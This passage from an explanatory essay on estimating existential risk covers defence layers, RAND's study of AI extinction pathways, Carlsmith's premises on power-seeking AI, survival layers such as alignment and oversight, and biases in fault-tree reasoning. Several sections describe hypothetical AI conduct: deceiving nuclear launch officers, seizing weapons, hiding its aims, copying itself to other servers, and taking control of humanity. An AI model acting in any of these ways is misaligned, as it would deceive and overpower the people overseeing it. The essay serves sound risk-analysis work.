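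The last term is easy to forget. As an invented example, suppose the catastrophe has a 10% probability and humanity would avoid all three endpoints in nine out of ten such cases. The first term is then 1%. If permanent disempowerment without a catastrophe has a 2% probability, the total is 3%, and an analyst who studied only catastrophes would have missed two-thirds of it.

Sienicki and Sienicki supply no numbers of their own. They state that they do not estimate the probability of extinction or carry out the standard engineering procedure of scoring each possible failure for how often it occurs and how easily people can detect it. They also don't claim that any pathway is more likely than another. Most of their conclusions follow from their definitions, so the framework can help find a gap in an argument but not estimate how likely anyone is to make that mistake.

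Some of the definitions are also hard to apply. Human agency, defined as people's practical ability to shape and revise important decisions, is represented on a scale from 0 to 1 that is acknowledged to have no calibration or threshold. It's clear what would count as extinction, but two analysts could watch the same country hand its courts over to AI and disagree about whether its citizens still had meaningful influence.

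### Prevention, response and resilience

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, grouped the steps more coarsely, by which of three layers of defence might stop them. Prevention makes it less likely that a catastrophe begins. Response keeps a catastrophe from becoming a severe global one. Resilience keeps a severe global catastrophe from killing everyone or from preventing a long-term recovery. The boundaries between layers are not sharp, and one measure can strengthen more than one layer.

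They argued that prevention usually works because people tend to notice and expand activities that help them, and to avoid activities that hurt them. A process that harms large numbers of people must therefore either need very little human help or get around this tendency. The computing service gets around it because it is cheap and reliable for years. More and more organisations adopt it, and the harm comes only once they all depend on it.

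To see why a layer might fail, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classified risks by how they begin. Natural risks, such as asteroids, begin without human involvement. For the rest, they considered how many people it takes to set off the danger and what those people know:

| What the people involved know or intend | Few people | Many people |
|---|---|---|
| They do not foresee the harm | Unseen risk | Latent risk |
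| They foresee the harm but do not intend it | Accident risk | Commons risk |
| They intend the harm | Malicious risk | Conflict risk |

Asbestos was a latent risk because builders used it widely before anyone realised it damaged health, though it never threatened extinction. In a commons risk, people know about the damage but carry on because each of them gains by doing so.

The outage fits more than one of these categories. The bad update was an accident involving a handful of people, but it was so destructive because thousands of separate purchasing decisions had created dependence on one supplier. If the buyers did not know of the danger, that part of the pathway was latent. If they knew but could not afford to be the only ones paying for a second supplier, it was a commons problem. Better procedures for installing updates would address the accident but leave the dependence in place.

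A second classification covers how a catastrophe grows after people could first react to it. Some catastrophes are already large by then. Others grow enormously in a few steps, which Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call leverage, or spread through many moderate steps, which they call cascading. They describe an engineered virus released by terrorists that eventually kills everyone as malicious in origin and cascading in growth.

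They concluded that spending substantially on all three layers is usually best. The reason is diminishing returns, as Aird noted when he recommended a similar spread of effort. Once people have taken the cheap and effective steps in one layer, the next pound usually does more good in another. The argument is weaker when one layer can do little, as with a danger that would leave no survivors once it began.

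Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also wanted societies to deal with risk factors, which are conditions such as bad global governance that would not cause extinction by themselves but weaken the defences. Like the power cut in the fault tree, a risk factor can weaken several layers at once.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' approach differs from an earlier classification by Avin and colleagues, which lists 45 critical systems that a disaster might damage. A natural pandemic and an engineered one might damage the same systems and spread in the same way, yet call for different policies, because only the engineered one begins with people a government might stop. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues thought the two approaches complemented each other.

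Their own scheme covers only extinction, not other existential catastrophes, which affects what resilience can mean. A bunker with enough food and people is a good defence against extinction, but it does nothing for a healthy population that has permanently lost control of its institutions.

*No Place to Hide?* compares how well different regions would withstand disasters that kill large numbers of people, including nuclear war, pandemics and large cyberattacks. It found no place that is resilient to all of them. Australia did best across the widest range of scenarios, but it would still depend on continued trade and international cooperation. The factors that most often helped were isolation, self-sufficiency, good government and decentralisation, many of which conflict with each other.

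### RAND's search for a pathway to extinction

In 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute best known for its work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, by describing one. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, wrote about it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

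They set a demanding standard, counting only the death of every human being and not the collapse of society. They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would want to. They examined three ways it might try: nuclear war, engineered pathogens, and malicious geoengineering, meaning deliberately heating the planet until nobody could live on it.

They found no plausible way for nuclear war to cause extinction. Vermeer wrote that even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, some people would probably survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter (a long period of cold caused by soot in the atmosphere), because humans are so numerous and widely dispersed.

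The same obstacle applies to pathogens. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thought that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Communities would isolate themselves as the disease spread, so an AI would have to find and kill them separately. The team couldn't determine whether a pathogen was a likely extinction risk. The Sociable's *RAND Wargames To See If AI Could Wipe Out Humanity* quotes the team as concluding that "we cannot rule out the possibility."

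Geoengineering came closest to disproving the hypothesis. The team judged it a true extinction threat because certain very powerful greenhouse gases could in principle make the Earth uninhabitable, but found it unclear how AI would be instrumental in causing this.

Vermeer listed four things an AI would need to cause human extinction: the objective of doing so, control of the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and the ability to keep running without people. The last matters because a pandemic that killed most of humanity would also kill the people who maintain power stations and data centres, and an AI that depended on them would probably stop before it could deal with the survivors. Vermeer thought it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

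Vermeer also wrote that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. This is evidence against a purely prosaic pathway to extinction through these three technologies. It is much weaker evidence against prosaic pathways in general, because the team excluded collapse and did not study disempowerment. A society could lose its computing service, its industry and its future without meeting any of his four conditions.

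The report itself does not fully separate collapse from extinction. As quoted in The Sociable, it says that a disaster that left a viable population could still carry a high risk of extinction, because the survivors would be far more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe. It also says that a combination of disasters might cause extinction even if none of them would alone. An event tree therefore needs more branches after "some people survive".

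The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise public awareness of these dangers, objected in *Yes RAND AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) that an advanced AI would have no reason to limit itself to three methods. The criticism is fair, because ruling out a few methods leaves the others available, just as a beginner at chess would still lose to Stockfish if a few of its moves were ruled out.

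The Observatory also argued that an AI would not need to kill everyone directly. It could gain control first and then spend as long as it liked deciding what to do. The Observatory's example was the 1940 bombing of Rotterdam, which killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the Dutch population of nine million, and led the Netherlands to surrender. This is good evidence that taking control can require far less violence than extermination. However, the Dutch regained their country five years later because armies elsewhere had kept fighting. The example supports the link from violence to surrender, but a pathway to permanent disempowerment would also have to explain why no one would be left to reverse it.

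Researchers disagree about the last link in the nuclear case as well. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* reports that a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* said nuclear conflict has "extinction potential" this century, though with a low likelihood. The commission pointed to famine, which would reach regions far from the fighting. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 literature review, found it unclear how plausible nuclear war is as a cause of extinction. Researchers mostly disagree about whether anyone would survive the famine, and better models of food production could narrow that disagreement.

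Much depends on that final barrier, because the earlier ones may not last. The Observatory's reply notes that RAND examined three ways AI might cause nuclear weapons to be used and took two seriously: deceiving the people who can order a launch, and gaining unauthorised control of the weapons. RAND did not class them as extinction risks because it expected people to survive a nuclear winter. The Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026) recounts that RAND also concluded that AI could not cause the use of nuclear weapons "at present", because of strict safeguards in the systems that command them. That could change if a government made AI part of the decision to launch, which it might do to save a few minutes.

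## Putting probabilities on pathways

A government deciding whether to give AI a role in launching nuclear weapons would want to know how much this would increase the risk of war. It could estimate the increase by combining the probabilities on the branches of an event tree. The rules for combining them are simple, but people misapply them in ways that can make the estimate too high or too low.

### Chains, alternatives and shared causes

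Suppose a pathway has six steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole sequence is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.26,

or about 26%. Every step is likely, but the catastrophe at the end of them is not. The phrase "if all the earlier ones have happened" is essential. In the example of the computing service, engineers are unlikely to be locked out of their own systems on an ordinary day, but quite likely to be locked out on the day the service stops, because their login runs on it. The calculation needs the second probability.

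Alternative pathways have the opposite effect. If ten independent pathways each have a 1% chance of happening, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. An analyst who dismisses each pathway as improbable could overlook this combined probability.

In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) divide the ways AI could lead to the death of all or almost all humans into five groups, based on who intends the killing: states, other institutions, individuals, AI systems or nobody. They point out that humanity must prevent all five to survive. If the five are independent and each has a 90% chance of being prevented, the chance of preventing them all is about 59%.

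The failure probabilities of barriers also multiply, but only if the barriers fail independently. Suppose two barriers each fail 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, both barriers fail 0.01% of the time. But suppose a tenth of each barrier's failures come from a shared cause, such as a power cut that disables both. The shared cause occurs 0.1% of the time. Each barrier also fails separately 0.9% of the time, and those failures coincide about 0.008% of the time. In total, both barriers fail about 0.11% of the time, eleven times as often as if their failures were independent.

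A third barrier that the same power cut would disable hardly helps, since the total probability of failure stays just above 0.1%. If all three barriers were independent, it would be 0.0001%, a thousand times lower. Someone with money for one improvement should therefore usually spend it on reducing the shared cause, even though a new barrier is more visible.

### Detail makes a story convincing but less likely

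Adding a detail to a story can lower the story's probability but never raise it, because the detail is one more thing that has to be true. In symbols, P(A and B) ≤ P(A). People often judge the more detailed story more likely anyway, a mistake that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named the conjunction fallacy in 1983.

In one of their experiments, at a forecasting conference in 1982, they asked some professional forecasters for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked others for the probability that, in the same year, the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. An invasion together with a suspension is only one of the ways a suspension could happen, yet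 its average estimate was more than three times as high.

The invasion makes the story more convincing because it gives the two countries a reason to break off relations. Each forecaster judged only one of the two events, so none contradicted himself. The forecasters who saw the shorter question may not have thought of Poland. If so, their estimate may have been too low, rather than the other group's being too high.

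This matters for anyone who writes out causal pathways, since a good one is full of convincing detail. A reader who learns from it that hospitals and fuel suppliers depend on the same computing company has good reason to raise their estimate of a long national emergency. But they should raise it for long emergencies in general, and keep it above their estimate for that particular story. Counting cases can also help. Tversky and Kahneman found that people made the mistake much less often when asked how many of 100 people fitted a description than when asked for a percentage.

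### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) divided the argument that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six premises. He gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true, so multiplying the probabilities gives the chance that all six are true. The argument concerns systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy.

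| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great damage, for example more than $1 trillion in total | 65% |
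| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith called the estimate highly unstable, and in May 2022 he added a note that his figure had risen to more than 10%. Modest increases in the first five probabilities are enough to double the product. If they were 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, the product would be 10.4%. None of these increases exceeds 12 percentage points, and it would be hard to prove any of the new values wrong.

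In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, AI safety researcher Nate Soares agreed that the risk was at least 5% but thought that number was much too low. A common objection to estimates of this kind is that they commit what Eliezer Yudkowsky, another researcher in the field, called the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone commits this fallacy by dividing an event into many stages and giving each a moderate probability, which yields a small product that reflects the number of stages more than the evidence.

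Analysts can go wrong by treating the stages as independent. Suppose an analyst considers six steps separately, gives each a 50% chance, and multiplies them to get 1.6%. But suppose the first two steps would happen only in a world where companies are reckless and regulators weak, and each of the other four is 90% likely in such a world. The correct figure is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9⁴, or about 16%, which is ten times as high.

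The other way is to leave out alternative routes. Carlsmith said he was examining only one version of the worry. His 5% excludes terrorists who use AI as a weapon, people who gradually hand over control to systems that never sought it, and everything after 2070, so it would be a mistake to quote it as the total existential risk from AI.

Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps is still valid when each is conditional on the steps before it, as Carlsmith's are. He also included an appendix on the problems with multi-step arguments. Some critics misread his premises. One complained that he saw only an 80% chance that anyone would try to build AI that acts as an agent, but the 80% is his probability that there will be strong incentives to build and deploy systems with all three of the properties he listed. A vaguer premise would deserve a higher probability but would make the next premise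 harder to judge.

Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, made the opposite criticism, that a single number for each step hides how uncertain it is. He let the probabilities of the steps range over several orders of magnitude, reached a best estimate of about 1.6%, and argued that the risk is more likely than not below 3%. He warned that averages mislead when the uncertainty is so wide. But someone who has to decide now still needs the average. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the risk is 0.1% and a 40% chance that it is 20%. We then probably live in the low-risk world, but the overall chance of catastrophe is still about 8%.

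### Splitting a category raises its estimate

How an analyst divides up the possibilities can also change the answer when the evidence stays the same. Tversky and the psychologist Derek Koehler explained this in 1994 with support theory, which holds that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Each description gets a certain amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A rather than B is

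s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

where s is the support. When someone splits A into parts, the parts together usually get more support than A did as a whole. For example, if "an AI catastrophe" has a support of 1 and "no AI catastrophe" has 9, the judged probability is 10%. If "a sudden seizure of power" and "a gradual loss of control" get 0.8 and 0.7 when listed separately, the probability rises to 1.5/10.5, or about 14%, although nobody has learned anything about AI.

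In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, students estimated what share of American deaths had various causes. Those asked about natural causes as a whole said 58% on average. Other students estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their average estimates added up to 73%. The estimate for unnatural causes rose from 32% to 53% when Tversky and Koehler split the category into accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes.

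More than 90% of American deaths have natural causes. Splitting the natural causes therefore made the students' estimates more accurate, while splitting the unnatural causes made them less accurate. A longer list raises the estimate whether or not the increase is warranted, so a higher estimate after splitting does not by itself show that the analysis has improved. Psychologists have found a related effect when someone leaves branches out of a fault tree.

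Dividing a pathway into more steps tends to lower its estimated probability, while dividing a risk into more pathways tends to raise the total. An analyst can check for both effects by estimating the same risk with a short breakdown and a long one. If the two estimates differ by a factor of five, at least one depends more on how the risk was divided than on evidence.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

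Even a careful calculation gives the probability of catastrophe only on the assumption that the calculation is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, wrote X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound, and used a standard rule of probability:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, so a reader gives it a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, the reader puts the chance of the catastrophe at one in a thousand. The case where the argument is sound then adds just under one in a billion to the total probability, and the case where it is flawed adds one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the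 argument is flawed.

A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw may be too low. Ord and colleagues cited a statistical estimate that journals in a large biomedical database would retract 0.1–1% of their papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Papers can also be wrong without being retracted. They also put the rate of dose errors in hospitals at about 1–2%, even though lives depend on getting the doses right.

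Their main test case was the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. A safety analysis for the RHIC, an American collider, put the risk from a hypothetical form of matter at less than two in a billion per year of operation. If each of the analysis's roughly 30 steps had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the stated risk.

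The argument turned out to have a flaw. It relied partly on the fact that similar natural collisions had not destroyed the Moon or the stars we can see. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005 that observers can exist only on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, below one in a trillion per year, but the collider had already run for five years on the basis of the flawed argument.

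A physicist who had co-written a safety analysis spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a larger machine, the Large Hadron Collider. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts this and makes the same objection, that the chance that such a number is wrong is far greater than the number itself.

One reply is that an error could just as well mean the true risk is lower. Ord and colleagues answered that almost any other value is higher than one in a billion, so doubt about a tiny estimate raises it. This answer doesn't apply to AI, where many estimates are several per cent. Suppose an argument puts the risk at 5% and has a 20% chance of being unsound. If the risk is 10% when the argument is unsound, the total is 6%, but if it is 1%, the total is 4.2%. People who use the formula to show that uncertainty makes AI more dangerous are therefore assuming that the risk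 is higher if the argument is unsound, which is what they need to prove.

The weakest input is the probability of catastrophe if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues acknowledged that nobody has much idea what it should be. In their example, lowering it from one in a thousand to one in a million would reduce the total probability of catastrophe to two in a billion. Choosing a value requires asking how the catastrophe could happen if the experts were mistaken, which is a question about causal pathways. They also considered the objection that their reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that this won't end the world. They replied that dropping it has no plausible way of ending the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel out.

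Independent arguments reduce the danger. The analysis of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider had three parts. The first was that any black holes would decay, the second that any which didn't would be unlikely to lose their electric charge in the way a disaster would require, and the third that dangerous ones would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. The conclusion would fail only if all three arguments did. But arguments, like barriers, can fail from a common cause, such as a mistaken theory they all rely on.

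### Counting the ways to survive

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, turned the usual method around. Instead of asking what would have to happen for AI to destroy humanity, they asked what would have to happen for humanity to survive, and found four main possibilities:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific obstacles keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
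- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans research that would make it extremely powerful.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

They treated the four as layers of protection, so that humanity is destroyed only if every layer fails. The probability of destruction is therefore the product of four failure probabilities, each on the assumption that the earlier layers have failed. By destruction they meant extinction, near-extinction or a loss of the ability to make meaningful choices, at any time in the next few thousand years. They illustrated the method with invented characters, who give each layer these chances of success:

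| Character | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

Cappelen and colleagues concluded that the risk is substantial, at least 5%, because anyone who puts it lower must be very confident about something specific. For example, someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance must give alignment and oversight together at least 75% to keep the risk at or below 5%. This is a fair challenge to people who dismiss the danger without saying which layer they are relying on.

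The paper also contains two small examples of argument failure. For someone who thinks each layer has between a 5% and a 25% chance of success, it gives the chance of destruction as roughly 24% to 81%, but the lower figure should be about 32%, the chance of four failures at 75% each. It also gives the strong optimist's chance of survival as 6,561 times the pessimist's, but 6,561 is the ratio of their chances of destruction. Their chances of survival are 99.99% and 34%, which differ by less than a factor of three. Neither error affects the main conclusion.

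In a commentary on the paper, the philosopher Leonard Dung objected that humanity might survive in other ways. For instance, people might lose control of many powerful AI systems, all of which hold each other in check so that none can destroy humanity. If the list leaves out some ways of surviving, the method gives only an upper bound on the risk. Adding a catch-all for other survival stories doesn't help, since nobody can estimate the probability of scenarios they haven't thought of.

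The traditional method has the opposite weakness, because an argument like Carlsmith's covers only some of the ways we could be destroyed and so gives a lower bound. Dung therefore recommended using both methods. The true probability should lie between the two bounds, and if the lower bound is above the upper one, at least one of the estimates must be wrong.

In their published December 2025 reply, Cappelen and colleagues agreed that their estimate was in principle an upper bound on the risk, and were happy to add rival AI systems as a fifth survival story. But they doubted that they had overestimated the risk by much. They compared their method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons the friend might stay away, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter. The friend could have some other reason, but that would be surprising.

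The comparison is weak because hosts have seen many guests fail to turn up, but nobody has seen a civilisation survive extremely powerful AI. The size of the overestimate also depends on how likely the missing story is. A fifth layer with a 50% chance of success would halve the moderate optimist's risk to about 3.1%, while one with a 10% chance would lower it only to about 5.6%.

Both bounds also assume that the individual probabilities are right. If someone is too pessimistic about alignment, their supposed lower bound can be too high. The two methods must also estimate the same thing, but Carlsmith's estimate ends in 2070 and includes disempowerment, while Cappelen and colleagues look thousands of years ahead and don't count losing political control alone as destruction.

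*What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) shows how much the estimated risk can vary when someone claims to know nothing and gives every possibility an equal chance. If each of the four layers has a 50% chance of working, the risk is 6.25%. But some oversight methods would use AI to monitor AI, which works only if the monitoring AI is aligned. If half of oversight's 50% chance depends on such methods, oversight has only a 25% chance of working once alignment has failed, and the risk rises to 9.4%. If a third of the 50% depends on alignment and another third on a ban, the risk is 10.4%.

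Adding a catch-all layer for unknown survival stories, also at 50%, lowers the original 6.25% to 3.1%. If the catch-all contains four separate stories at 50% each, the risk falls to 0.39%. The highest of these estimates is about 27 times the lowest, and none of the changes reflects new evidence about AI.

Grossi also pointed out that trying to strengthen one layer can weaken another. A failed ban might stop funding for research without stopping AI, leaving people with outdated methods for controlling the systems that eventually arrive. Suppose an attempted ban raises the moderate optimist's probability of a cultural plateau from 50% to 60%, but if the ban fails, the chance that oversight works falls from 50% to 30%. The total risk then rises from 6.25% to 7%, even though a ban has become more likely.

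The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh questioned whether one successful layer is enough. If AI never becomes extremely powerful but spreads through every institution, it might still weaken society until some shock makes it collapse. Cappelen and colleagues replied that a technical plateau by definition rules out AI that could cause extinction over a long period. This definition keeps the calculation valid but makes the layer harder to satisfy, so anyone who gave it 50% while thinking only of superintelligence should now give it a lower probability.

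### What such numbers are good for

The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* rejects such estimates because extinction from AI has no close enough precedent. The extinction of other species and the Industrial Revolution, for example, are no guide to whether people could lose control of a superintelligent system. This is a strong objection to treating a 5% estimate of extinction risk from AI like an insurer's figure for house fires.

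*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends rough estimates with the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching it. Those engineers also lacked large statistical trials. When doing nothing is also a choice and no better probabilities are available, people have to act on imprecise and contested ones. This is true, but it doesn't show that one number is enough, since a decision-maker could use a range of probabilities instead.

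The numbers are more useful for finding out what people disagree about. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes a decades-long dispute in California among oil companies, fishermen and environmental groups over old offshore oil platforms. A quantitative model focused the discussion on specific assumptions and options, and 20 of the 22 organisations agreed on a plan. AI is a harder case because the people in California could at least study real platforms.

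Estimates can also show which premise most deserves study. In Carlsmith's chain, evidence that raised the third premise from 40% to 80% would double the total, from 5% to 10%. Certainty that the last premise is true would add less than half a percentage point. This comparison is useful even if every number is somewhat wrong, but not if the chain leaves out the main danger.

Agreement between estimates is weaker evidence than it looks. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that AI models gave an average answer of 10.2%, with nine in ten between 3.5% and 15.8%, while human experts did not converge. The models probably learned from much of the same writing about AI risk, so their agreement may have a common cause. The typical answer also rose from 7.0% for the cheapest models to 13.2% for the most expensive, a larger difference than we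 should expect if the models' agreement showed that they were right.

Probabilities are most credible where the links are narrow and measurable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a method that breaks a scenario into a sequence of events, estimates the risk without AI as a baseline, and uses test results to judge how much AI changes each step. Researchers have applied it to nine models of cybersecurity risk. Cyberattacks leave records, so analysts can check at least some of their figures against what attackers do. Even in cybersecurity, interactions between parts of the system remain a central difficulty.

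For existential catastrophe, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that experts dispute both the structure of the scenarios and their input values. Analysts often respond by describing several scenarios without explicit probabilities. It would be better to give a range for each link, say which links are supported by data, and repeat the calculation with a different tree. The exact total matters little if a policy lowers the risk in every version. If the policy lowers the risk in one tree but raises it in another, a more precise total won't settle whether to adopt it.

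## Why pathways are left off the list

Repeating an estimate with a different tree helps only if the second tree includes something important that the first one left out. People are bad at noticing such gaps, even in familiar subjects. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed this in *Fault Trees* (1978) with a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start.

### A car that will not start

The full diagram had six main branches, each divided into more specific causes, and a seventh for "all other problems". The psychologists showed it to 93 college students and asked how many of every 100 starting failures each branch would account for. Two smaller groups of students got diagrams with three of the six main branches removed. Their instructions said that the categories probably did not cover every possibility, so a student who noticed the gaps could have put the missing failures under "all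 other problems". Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, report the average answers:

| Branch | Full diagram (93 students) | First short diagram (29) | Second short diagram (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | removed |
| Starting system | 19.5% | removed | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | removed |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | removed | 34.3% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | removed |
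| Mischief | 5.1% | removed | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
| Correct share for "all other problems" | 7.8% | 46.8% | 61.1% |

The correct share for "all other problems" is the total that students with the full diagram gave to that category and the removed branches. With the first short diagram, the share should have grown sixfold, but it less than doubled. The students attributed most of the failures from the removed branches to the branches still shown. In a second study, people who saw a short diagram also thought a car was less likely to fail to start, so leaving out causes lowered their estimate of the overall risk.

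"Correct" here means consistent with the other students. Nobody compared the answers with repair records, and the full-diagram group may have been wrong about cars. But both groups answered the same question, so their answers should have agreed.

Fischhoff and colleagues repeated the test with professional mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average. Answers from the 13 who saw the full diagram implied that 44.1% of failures belonged under "all other problems" in the first short diagram. The 16 who saw that short diagram put only 21.5% there. Slovic and colleagues concluded that the experts were almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing failures to "all other problems", while students with the same diagram moved about 16%. The groups of mechanics were small, but a later study, *Ease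 of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about a subject were less biased, though they still did not adjust enough. Expertise therefore seems to reduce the problem without removing it.

Researchers have disagreed about the cause. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations:

- **Availability:** people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, and a missing branch no longer brings its examples to mind.
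- **Ambiguity:** people may remember a missing cause but count it under a branch that is still there.
- **Credibility:** people may trust whoever drew the diagram to have included the main causes.

They varied how credible the cover story was, and separately examined which causes people could think of and how people sorted them. They found that availability broadly threatened such estimates and that ambiguity could add to the threat.

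An analyst listing existential risks who counts a pathogen designed with AI under "AI" instead of "biotechnology" still includes it in the total, but one who never thinks of hospitals that can't work without their software leaves that risk out. Adding a blank row marked "other" does little to prevent such omissions, because it doesn't bring any causes to mind. *Fault Trees* also reports that presenting one branch as two made it seem more important, as support theory would later predict. A well-studied hazard that experts have divided into many scenarios can therefore gain weight relative to one that nobody has examined.

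### What people happen to think of

Estimates of ordinary causes of death show how far availability can mislead people. In studies that Slovic and colleagues describe, Americans judged homicide to be about as common a cause of death as stroke, which killed about 11 times as many people. Two newspapers on opposite coasts had run about three times as many articles on homicides as on deaths from disease, although disease killed nearly 100 times as many people as homicide. Slovic and colleagues warned that this does not prove the newspapers caused the mistake, since editors may also print what their readers already care about. Public health statistics were available to correct the mistake, but no such statistics exist for existential catastrophes, so an equally lopsided list of pathways could go uncorrected for decades.

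Even when people have experienced a hazard, their experience can be a poor guide. The geographer Robert Kates found in 1962 that people living on flood plains assumed the next flood could be no worse than the largest recent one. Researchers have to imagine an existential catastrophe, and what they imagine depends partly on who they are. A programmer might easily think of an AI system that copies itself to another server, while a hospital manager would be more likely to notice that the wards have thrown away their paper forms. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) notes that most of the field works in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, so its members are likely to meet many of the same people and read many of the same things.

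DiGiovanni calls the general problem biased sampling, because the hypotheses people have thought of are not a random selection of the relevant ones. He lists personal interests, chance conversations and reading among the causes. He also includes the founder effect, in which the ideas of a community's first members keep an outsized influence, and information cascades, in which people adopt a view because others have and in turn influence others to adopt it.

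Biased discovery can leave some pathways off a list and exaggerate others, since discussion can make a danger seem larger than the evidence warrants. When biologists publicly raised remote risks from recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different organisms, they first won praise for being responsible. Then the scarier scenarios got the most publicity, and some people in the debate forgot that the dangers were hypothetical.

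### Why the direction of the bias is hard to know

If people knew which way their list was skewed, they could correct for it, but DiGiovanni thinks that those who want to do the most good for the whole world usually can't know this. In his example, someone campaigning for the welfare of digital minds, meaning AI systems that might have feelings, learns of a new objection. Sympathy for AI systems could make it easier for a misaligned one to take over. The question is whether this should make the campaigner more pessimistic about all the effects they haven't thought of.

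Whether one objection is a sign of many more depends on how campaigners came across it. It may be if they rarely hear criticism, but it means little if critics publish every objection they can think of. A careful campaigner would need to know how likely they were to hear of such an objection under each possible set of undiscovered effects, and DiGiovanni sees no good way to estimate this.

The assessment of a policy can change greatly if good and bad effects are not equally easy to find. Suppose a planner has identified ten effects of a policy, all equally large, of which eight are good and two are bad. If the planner's search finds 40% of both kinds, there are 20 good effects and five bad ones, and the policy looks excellent. If it finds 40% of the good effects but only 10% of the bad ones, there are 20 of each, and the policy achieves nothing on balance. The planner has the same list in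 both cases and could tell them apart only by knowing what share of each kind the search had found. Calculating that directly would require the complete list.

According to DiGiovanni, a wish to act may bring to mind hypotheses that make interventions look good, while self-interest or some kinds of risk aversion may bring to mind ones that make them look bad. He rejects the assumption that these biases cancel out, because not knowing the direction of the net bias is different from knowing that it is zero. The same biases affect everyday plans, but he thinks undiscovered possibilities matter much less there than when someone counts every effect on the world. He therefore doesn't conclude that people should doubt all their beliefs.

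Guessing what kind of pathway is missing may be easier than guessing how the missing pathways would affect a decision. A list drawn up entirely by software engineers probably has too few pathways through hospital staffing or farming. But some of the missing pathways could count against a policy and others in its favour. In the earlier example of AI safety inspections, a forgotten pathway in which hospitals dismiss their human staff would count against the inspections, while one in which a small company releases a dangerous system by mistake would count in favour of them.

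### Sexy and unsexy risks

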